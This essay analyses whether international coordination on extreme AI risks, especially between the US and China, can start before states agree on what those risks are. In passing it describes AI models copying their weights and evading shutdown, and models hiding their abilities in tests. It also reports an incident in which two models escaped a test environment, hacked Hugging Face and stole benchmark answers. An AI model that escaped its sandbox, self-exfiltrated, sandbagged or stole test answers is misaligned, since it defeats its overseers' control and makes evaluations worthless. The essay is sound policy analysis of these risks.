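# Can international coordination on extreme AI risks start before states agree on the risks?

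## The question and its background

International coordination on extreme AI risks means governments adjusting their actions to what other governments do or are expected to do, in order to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. It ranges from exchanging information to accepting limits on what companies may build. In September 2026 the United States and China, home to the most capable AI developers, took a modest step of this kind. After a three-day summit in Washington, they announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI scheduled for November, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Shortly before the summit, Xiao (2026) noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that their last official dialogue on AI was in May 2024.

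Xi Jinping and Donald Trump describe the danger of AI differently. Xi spoke at the White House of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". Trump had just written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times took as a sign that he still opposed guardrails (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). Eleven days before the summit, he had blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). China's official account of the talks proposed jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026), which concerns how people use AI rather than whether they can control it. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control (Euronews,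 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The two official texts even name the channel differently. ChinaTechNews.com reprinted both in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese text to "AI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind, though researchers usually keep the word for AI that outperforms people at almost everything. Berkowitz (2026) points out a more important problem for anyone who has to operate the channel in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel for and what notice each side would give.

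Can states begin to coordinate on extreme AI risks before they agree on what those risks are, how they would arise and how likely they are? If so, which kinds of coordination can start early and which must wait?

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a series of steps, unlike a system that only plays chess. The model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by repeatedly running data through it, measuring how far its output is from what they want, and changing the weights slightly to reduce the error.

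Training a model takes arithmetic, and the total amount is the model's training compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Laws and proposals often mention 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to do that many. A data centre with 100,000 such chips, all running at full speed, would need about twelve days.

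Regulators like to use training compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, found similar figures in several countries. South Korea uses roughly 10^26 FLOP as a reference point, alongside capability and social impact. A Chinese standards framework has a separate tier for advanced systems near the same mark, and a bipartisan draft bill in the US Congress aims at a comparable threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP as an international anchor, together with a test of whether the model's capabilities go well beyond the earlier state of the art. Such figures become outdated quickly. The largest training runs probably passed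 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference produced with Chinese and foreign experts, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no compute threshold. It also counts systems built on top of models, including agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, and robots. Including these systems makes sense because a model that can run programs and send messages on its own can do more damage than the same model limited to a chat window, even though its training compute is the same.

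### Extreme risks and threat models

An extreme AI risk is a possible harm from advanced AI on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or collapse of critical systems. The term covers harms of this size whatever their cause. Published lists of these risks partly overlap. GCSP's article names four dangers: cyber escalation, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by experts from many countries, groups risks by cause: malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, which include loss of control and ordinary unreliability; and effects on society, such as disruption of labour markets. The World Internet Conference's study excludes military uses, so it probably does not cover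 an AI-assisted attack on nuclear command systems, which is on GCSP's list.

Estimates of likelihood differ far more than the lists of risks do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of people who had published at or attended top AI conferences. In that survey, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if someone builds AI that outperforms humans at every task. In September 2026, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at 10%, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). These estimates are judgements, since there is no record of past cases to count. The World Internet Conference considers the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks still poorly understood,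 and treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing concerns.

To act on a listed danger, a government needs a threat model, which is an account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps and under which conditions. The rest of this discussion uses three short examples.

In biological misuse, a small group that wants to cause an epidemic but lacks the expertise uses an AI model to design a pathogen and solve the problems that would otherwise have stopped the group. Specialists call the added ability "uplift". A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing raises the possibility that small groups or individuals could gain capabilities that only advanced state laboratories once had.

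In a cyberattack, a hostile government or criminal group could use AI agents to find weaknesses in a power grid's software and exploit them before defenders can repair them. According to GCSP's article, state hackers already use frontier models to automate attacks, though their attacks so far have fallen far short of collapsing a country's infrastructure. CISS adds that a government that already distrusts a rival could mistake an AI-enabled incident for deliberate escalation.

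Loss of control, which can happen without an attacker, means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and the operators cannot reliably stop or correct them. For instance, a model might copy its weights to computers outside the company that runs it and keep working there after the company tries to shut it down. Definitions differ in how severe the failure must be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also includes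 systems that resist oversight or repeatedly improve themselves. A model that evaded shutdown for an afternoon, until engineers cut the power, would arguably meet the last two definitions but would not meet the first.

The choice of threat model determines which safeguards to work on. Against biological misuse, a government can restrict who uses a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests. Those measures do little against loss of control, where the system itself is the source of harm and developers have to test for behaviour such as deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown. Because the safeguards differ, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recommends analysing the two threats separately, while noting that a loss of control could itself enable weapons production or cyberattacks. National bodies already differ in which threats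 they cover. South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, whereas the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on weapons and cybersecurity. Misuse and loss of control can also overlap. The Singapore Consensus points out that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous system.

### Why the problem is international

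A pathogen made in one country can spread to others, and an attack over the internet can start anywhere. AI models also cross borders. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, which anyone can download and run, and American firms have begun using them. A government that sets strict rules for its own developers may therefore still leave its citizens exposed to a system from abroad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a single actor will struggle to manage some of these hazards, though it adds that countries do not need identical regulation as long as they attend to the gaps between their rules.

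Competition makes coordination harder. Suppose two governments both believe that racing ahead carries a real chance of disaster, and both would prefer that everyone slow down. If only one slows down, it loses economic and military ground and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds, so each has a reason to keep going. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it applies to companies as much as to states. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), which is mainly about companies and public authorities, describes the same difficulty in preparing for accidents, where the benefits are spread across everyone but the costs fall on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity.

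Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown that month but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI also slowed its development, so companies can show restraint on their own despite competition. Amodei doubted that this would be enough, writing that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". He also wanted Washington to keep denying China the best chips, and China's foreign ministry responded by complaining about "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

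The collective action argument applies only to governments that take the danger seriously and are afraid to act on it alone. A government that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely will see a joint slowdown as a sacrifice with little benefit, whatever its rival does. Disagreement about the risks can therefore determine whether two states have a common problem to solve, which is why disputes over threat models matter to governments as well as specialists.

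When governments do agree to hold back, each needs verification, a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement. For a limit on training compute, this might involve inspecting data centres. For a promise to test models before release, a second laboratory might repeat the tests. Few countries are ready to do this. The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the study used public information, it may have missed secret work by security agencies, but secret capacity does little to reassure a foreign government.

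### Three positions

Some, including Mengesha, argue that institutions should start building ways to coordinate now, because these "cannot wait for consensus on threat vectors", meaning the routes by which harm would arrive. Others argue that states need common definitions and threat models before they can make worthwhile commitments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) comes close to this view. It proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on the risks and remedies as a step towards consensus on when AI development may safely continue. Others would start with a narrow technical exchange. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend that the US and China meet regularly about a short list of shared risks, modelled on the two countries' existing talks about military safety at sea.

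## What it means to agree on a risk, and what it means to coordinate

People who want states to agree on the risks first often have a different kind of agreement in mind from people who think this can wait. Two governments may use the same word for a danger, expect it to arise in the same way, or assign it the same probability, and a diplomat could describe any of these as "agreeing on the risk". "Coordination" is just as loose a term, covering both a yearly meeting of officials and foreign inspectors in a data centre.

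### Six layers of agreement

Arden and Belmar are imaginary states whose companies train frontier models. The two states' leaders meet and promise to work together against "loss of control", which gives them a shared name for the risk.

Their officials then try to define the term. Arden uses the strictest of the definitions quoted earlier, while Belmar's is broad enough to include a model that evades shutdown for an afternoon. Until they agree on a definition, Belmar will treat such an incident as an emergency and Arden will treat it as a software fault.

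Even if Arden accepts the wider definition, the two may still have different threat models. Arden's scientists expect a company's model to deceive its testers and copy its weights elsewhere, while Belmar's security service expects criminals to steal a model, remove its safeguards and release it on purpose. Arden therefore wants better testing inside laboratories, and Belmar wants tighter security around the weights.

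Even if two states, Arden and Belmar, share a threat model, they may disagree about how likely a disaster is and when it would happen. Arden might put the chance at 5% and Belmar at 0.1%. If both say 5%, but Arden means by 2030 and Belmar means by 2100, only Arden has a strong reason to act this year.

They may also differ on what is unacceptable. If both agree that the chance is 1%, Arden might consider that intolerable whatever the benefits, while Belmar might accept it for the sake of faster medical research and keeping up with Arden. More data will not end this dispute, because it is about values.

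Finally, states can disagree about what evidence would settle the matter. Arden would raise its estimate if a model hid its abilities during a test. Belmar finds such demonstrations artificial and would wait for an incident that did real damage. Agreeing on this helps even states that disagree about almost everything else, because they would know in advance which observation should change both their minds.

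States need not settle these layers in order. Arden and Belmar could agree that it would be intolerable for AI to help terrorists make a pathogen, even if one thinks the danger is close and the other thinks it is remote.

### How far experts agree

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries on the panel, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

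On average, the panel estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe within five years if governments and companies add no new safeguards. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts seemed to agree that the danger is serious but disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Asked for their top three concerns, only 26.8% of the experts included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice.

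Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that two experts who gave the same number may have pictured different routes to the same level of harm. The averages cannot show these differences in threat models. The panel was also geographically unrepresentative, with 79% of its members from Europe or North America, and worried experts may have been more willing to take part.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome vary even more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers who answered a survey question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Officials who ask a chatbot about the risk may therefore wrongly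 conclude that people agree on it.

Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, which has 339 members according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the May and June 2026 survey, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's figure for 2100 was 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Two governments that agree on how AI causes harm could therefore arrive at very different odds because their advisers disagree about how fast research will move in the next few years. Even if the experts agreed with each other, they would still be uncertain. In the panel's forecasts about AI more broadly, differences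 between experts account for only about half of the total variance, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

Definitions also matter a good deal. The median expert in the same survey gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031. The Delphi panel's estimate is higher, at 21.5%, although it covers a single risk, an earlier date and a death toll 20,000 times as large. The panel also counted damage to democracy and rights, which may explain part of the difference. A minister who read both studies would still get quite different impressions of how worried experts are.

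Researchers know less about how far they share threat models. The Existential Risk Observatory, with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, has begun a systematic review of published accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The project is meant to catalogue these accounts, find gaps and disagreements, and work towards a consensus among researchers, according to the Observatory's *Solving the Right Problem*. The team is still collecting documents and has no results, so nobody can yet say how many distinct threat models the field contains or which ones most researchers accept.

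Smaller reviews suggest that accounts of these risks vary widely and that many lack detail. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses three degrees of loss of control to cover 12 scenarios from the literature. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) found few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its present abilities to catastrophe. Chin also distinguishes sudden from gradual loss of control, which governments would have to monitor differently.

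One way to find out what evidence would settle these disputes is adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together on the questions that divide them. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI's risk to humanity over the next century. Saeri and colleagues recommend it for disagreements that their three rounds did not resolve.

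### How far governments agree

Official documents categorize the risks differently. In Chin's comparison, the EU's code of practice lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A Chinese framework separates risks inherent in AI technology from risks in its applications, such as "cognitive" and "ethical" ones. An American framework lists the qualities of trustworthy AI and does not prescribe particular types of risk. Only the European document treats loss of control as a separate category.

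The same word can also mean different things to the two sides. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* draws on first-hand experience of "Track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between experts. Chinese participants connected "AI safety" mainly with existing practical issues, such as American chip restrictions, content rules and copyright, while Americans were thinking of catastrophic risks and future AI agents that escape human control. Xi called in July for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that such words may refer to protecting users or to protecting China's own technology and national security from foreign threats.

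People with different priorities can still recommend the same measures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), the World Internet Conference study, puts present-day harms ahead of catastrophic risks. It still recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping a way to shut systems down wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. An American who expects catastrophe within a few years might well recommend the same things. The study does not represent the Chinese government's position, though, so it is only indirect evidence of what Beijing would accept.

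Governments also disagree about who should assess the evidence. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it, and China and Russia voted in favour (Euronews, 2026). In July the panel published its first findings, which the UN (2026) presented as a foundation for global policy. The experts serve in a personal capacity, and the panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) represents their "broad consensus", though individual members may not endorse every point. The United States might still accept particular findings, but it has no obligation to accept the panel's judgment when governments disagree about the evidence.

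### The claim that major powers already converge

The Strategic Foresight Group is much more optimistic. In July, it launched its report *The Essential Convergence* (2026) in Geneva. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026), the group found that approaches to extreme risks are increasingly complementary in the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. These approaches centre on the four dangers described earlier, from cyberattacks to loss of human control. Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a co-host of the launch, suggested at the event that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for rivals to cooperate (*Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, 2026).

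The evidence shows that similar names for dangers and similar safeguards, especially testing before release and reporting of serious incidents, appear in many countries. But the examples in GCSP's article are a mix of laws, drafts, guidance and company policies. The Emirati framework belongs to the company G42, and one of the Chinese frameworks comes from a laboratory in Shanghai and the organisation Concordia. The American executive order on the list sets up voluntary testing and concentrates on cybersecurity. A company's decision to test for loss of control is weak evidence of whether its government is worried about that risk.

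The case is strongest for misuse by terrorists and criminals, whom the US and China both regard as enemies. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a protocol on such misuse in May, and GCSP's article cites it as a sign of convergence. But the article describes loss of control as the most debated of the four dangers and the hardest to define.

None of this shows how likely each government thinks the dangers are, or what it would give up to avoid them. A law can require a test for a risk that its drafters consider remote. The Strategic Foresight Group's own proposal, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks, depends on further agreement. A summary republished by ICT4Peace calls for states to "align around shared definitions of extreme risks". Descriptions of the compact also differ on the number of dangers. ICT4Peace's launch announcement lists two "ultimate dangers" that the compact would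 prevent, weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of control, while GCSP's article refers to four "ultimate risks".

The group suggests what it calls demand-side governance for countries that cannot wait for the two leading powers. States that import AI would use certification, public purchasing or insurance rules to set safety conditions for systems sold in their markets. Brazil and South Africa could do this without any agreement between the United States and China, although they would have more leverage if both set the same conditions.

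### Seven forms of coordination

The least demanding form of coordination is contact, in which officials meet or keep a line open. They need a shared name for the subject, if only so that both sides send the right people. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the Americans sent technical experts to the US-China talks in Geneva in May 2024, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted towards politics and trade. A call on an open line can also go unanswered. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis telephone link, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

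In an exchange of practices, each side describes how it tests and protects its models. The sides need to define the risk narrowly enough to know they are discussing the same problem, but they do not need to agree on how likely it is. A government that thinks a danger is remote loses little by hearing how others test for it. It may lose something by explaining its own tests, because knowing how to detect a dangerous capability can help someone build it. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. He would probably share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary.

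States that disagree about a risk can still research it together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists loss-of-control risk assessment among its priorities, and scientists who disagree about the danger could study how to measure it if they agreed on the question and on what would count as an answer. Secrecy may be the greater obstacle. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that shared work can improve a rival's models, leak sensitive information or let a partner plant hidden flaws in shared software. They consider research on verification mechanisms and protocols particularly suitable for cooperation. Joint research may therefore require more trust than a telephone line, even where it requires little more agreement about the risk.

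Incident notice means telling another state about a dangerous event. States have to define which events count and how severe they must be, and the channel that the US and China announced in September does not specify either. GCSP's article lists events for companies to report within about 72 hours, including theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and failures of biological safeguards. The list also includes behaviour outside intended limits, which could cover many ordinary software bugs. The two states do not need a common threat model, because one can report that an AI agent has disabled a power station before anyone knows why. They also do not need to agree on how likely incidents are, because a government that thinks they are less likely just expects to use the channel less.

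States that use common tests run the same tests and compare the results, so they must agree on at least the part of the threat model that each test measures. For biological misuse, one laboratory might ask a model written questions about viruses, while another checks whether beginners can complete laboratory work with the model's help. A model could do well on the first test yet give beginners little practical help. If the test has a pass mark, the states must also agree on what is unacceptable. Singer (2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing start with how to test for extreme risks, since tests in both countries are immature and lack common standards. But some Chinese experts fear that joint evaluations could be used for spying, according to Geopolitechs, and would probably refuse inspections of a model's weights and code.

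A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated sign of danger appears. The parties have to agree on the sign and on a response to it, so they need common views about evidence and what is unacceptable. They can still disagree about whether the sign will ever appear.

Verified limits require the most agreement. A cap on training compute, for example, restricts states immediately, whereas a conditional commitment may never restrict them at all. Each government therefore has to believe that the danger is likely and near enough to justify the sacrifice. Governments also need an exact definition of what they are limiting, or inspectors won't know what to measure.

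The table shows the minimum agreement each arrangement would need to work. These minimums follow from what officials would have to do under each one, and a cautious government may well insist on more.

| Form of coordination | What states do | Agreement it needs | What they can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Meet or keep a line open | A shared name | Everything else |
| Exchange of practices | Describe how they test and protect models | A working definition | Threat model, likelihood, what is unacceptable, what evidence would settle the matter |
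| Joint research | Study the same question | A working definition and a view of what would count as an answer | Threat model, likelihood, what is unacceptable |
| Incident notice | Tell each other about dangerous events | A definition that includes severity | Threat model, likelihood, what evidence would settle the wider dispute |
| Common tests | Run the same tests and compare results | A definition and the part of the threat model being tested; for a pass mark, also what is unacceptable | Likelihood, timing and the rest of the threat model |
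| Conditional commitments | Promise an action if a stated sign appears | A definition, what evidence counts and what is unacceptable | Likelihood, timing and much of the threat model |
| Verified limits | Accept a limit and let others check it | An exact definition of what is limited, what is unacceptable, and estimates high enough on each side to justify the cost | Exact odds and possibly the reasons for the limit |

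### The 2026 dispute over US-China talks

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, American specialists disagreed about how much to attempt. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want an exchange of practices without negotiation. Technical experts would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks, starting with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable AI in critical infrastructure. Officials might also contact each other between meetings in urgent cases, which is close to incident notice. Red lines and limits on releasing models would have to wait until the two sides had built some trust. Most of this requires only shared names and working definitions, and even those could come out of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander endorse researchers Christina Knight and Scott Singer's suggestion that "a shared understanding of risk" should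 be one of the topics.

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does, and would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. Talks between the two would help both improve their safeguards and see how seriously the other understands the problem. Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other's intentions. On a strict reading, parallel action is not coordination, because neither government's conduct depends on the other's. It becomes coordination when one of them changes its tests, or worries less about a reckless rival, because of what it has learned from the talks.

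Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, would go further. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he thinks the talks could produce a "crisis management mechanism" and define red lines on issues such as cyber operations, biosecurity and model theft. The mechanism would require the same definitions as incident notice. The red lines would also require agreement on what is unacceptable. If states agreed on a response to crossing a red line, it would amount to a conditional commitment.

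Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, takes one of the most demanding positions in this debate. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that put some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Rivals would presumably want to verify such limits. His own article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, is less hopeful than this summary suggests. He writes that Beijing is far less likely to accept such constraints than it was to agree in 2024 that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons. He also wants to keep tight chip export controls and leave them out of the safety talks.

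Other organisations hold positions along the same range. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports dialogue and crisis channels but opposes binding commitments. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* proposes that the two governments define urgent safety concerns and consider controlling the speed of development.

The specialists differ partly because they judge China's willingness differently. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation was valuable, but the former officials thought a productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about almost every topic. The poll is weak evidence because it covered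 only 13 people, most of them Kimmel's own professional contacts.

The dispute also depends on which measures are worth taking alone. A government that tests whether its companies' models can help with biological weapons protects its own people even if its rival does nothing, and exchanging practices can improve that protection. Slowing the development of frontier models, however, runs into the collective action problem. If safety requires that kind of restraint, parallel action will fall short, a possibility Sheehan accepts. Governments would then have to negotiate, and the layers of agreement that technical talks can leave open would start to matter.

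## The argument for starting now, premise by premise

People who want an early start seldom set out their whole case in one place. Pieced together from several writers, it has five premises:

1. Some harms from advanced AI may be too large to learn from afterwards.
2. States may agree on the risks late, or only after a disaster.
3. International institutions take years to build.
4. Some measures are worth having on every serious view of the risk.
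5. Starting early costs little, and states can correct their mistakes.

Anyone who accepts all five premises should want states to start building such measures now, while they continue to argue about the risks. The argument covers only measures that are cheap, correctable and useful on every view of the risks, so it supports a telephone line between safety officials much more readily than a cap on training compute.

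Mengesha defends most of these premises. Much of the remaining support comes from inside the AI industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. Nolan stressed in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post by thezvi that reprints the text, puts the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,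 said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". He added that the steps need not come strictly in that order.

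### Harms too large to learn from

Most safety rules follow accidents. An aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault, and regulators order repairs to every aircraft of that type. This works because plenty of people and institutions remain to learn from the crash. Too few might remain after a pandemic that killed much of humanity, or after a disaster caused by AI systems that nobody could switch off. Mengesha argues that as the possible harm grows and the time to respond shrinks, learning from accidents becomes undesirable or impossible. Greminger similarly warns in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that the consequences of an unrestrained race could be irreversible.

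Amodei's main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July. Two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment, reached the open internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Governments could survive even that and learn from it. The premise therefore depends on more extreme scenarios, which experts disagree about most.

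The Hugging Face incident could also count against the premise, because a small failure came first and alarmed people enough to change their minds. Mengesha notes that many researchers expect such "warning shots" to make stricter measures politically possible. If small failures reliably precede large ones, states can wait for a small one before coordinating.

A warning helps only if the right people hear about it and understand it. According to Nolan, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Both are private companies with good reason to talk to each other. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company's systems, the Chinese government might spend those days treating the intrusion as an attack.

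Acting before a disaster also means acting on predictions, which can be wrong. Suppose a real emergency has a 1% chance of happening in any year. A monitoring system detects 90% of real emergencies and has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm in a year without one. Only one alarm in twelve would be real. Mengesha accepts that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If two duty officers speak on the telephone, eleven unnecessary calls for each real alarm do little harm. But if every frontier company has to halt training, governments may ignore the next alarm after a single mistake.

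### Agreement that comes too late

Mengesha's claim that coordination "cannot wait for consensus on threat vectors" rests on a comparison with nuclear safety and public health. Officials in those fields can usually recognise an accident or an outbreak. AI harms are harder to classify. A model might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself, leaving officials unsure whether they have an emergency. Nuclear safety and public health institutions also had decades to build trust and practise together, often after a disaster had created the political will. Mengesha thinks AI institutions must have that trust and practice before a disaster.

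He also criticises the habit of forecasting first and choosing a policy afterwards. People do nothing when they cannot agree on the forecast, and when they do agree, they may be too confident and their plan may fail in a future they did not expect. Parties that assign different probabilities to an event can still tell each other what they would do if it happened.

Mengesha would start inside individual countries, between pairs of friendly governments or in particular industries, rather than with a global treaty. These early efforts would use procedures that others could later join. He considers global coordination unrealistic at present if it requires shared threat models, uniform standards and binding enforcement.

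The July letter shows that people can support preparation while disagreeing about what they are preparing for. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, would like the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. Still, signing a letter is easy, and these people work in the same industry. Rival governments have much more to lose by agreeing before they know what the other side wants.

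Amodei himself gives a good argument for waiting. He writes that the 2023 calls for a pause "made little sense" because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Three more years of development produced the evidence that changed his mind. Waiting might likewise give states evidence that makes it easier for them to agree.

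But others can draw a different conclusion from the same evidence. Trump was still dismissing predictions of disaster after the Hugging Face incident. Amodei's point about 2023 also applies to slowing down, which helps only if researchers can use the time. But officials could have agreed then on whom to call in an emergency and practised the call, however weak the models were.

### What the precautionary principle allows

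The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for acting under scientific doubt. Governments endorsed a widely cited version in 1992 as Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation. The declaration is not a binding treaty. It also concerns the environment, so applying it to AI is an argument by analogy.

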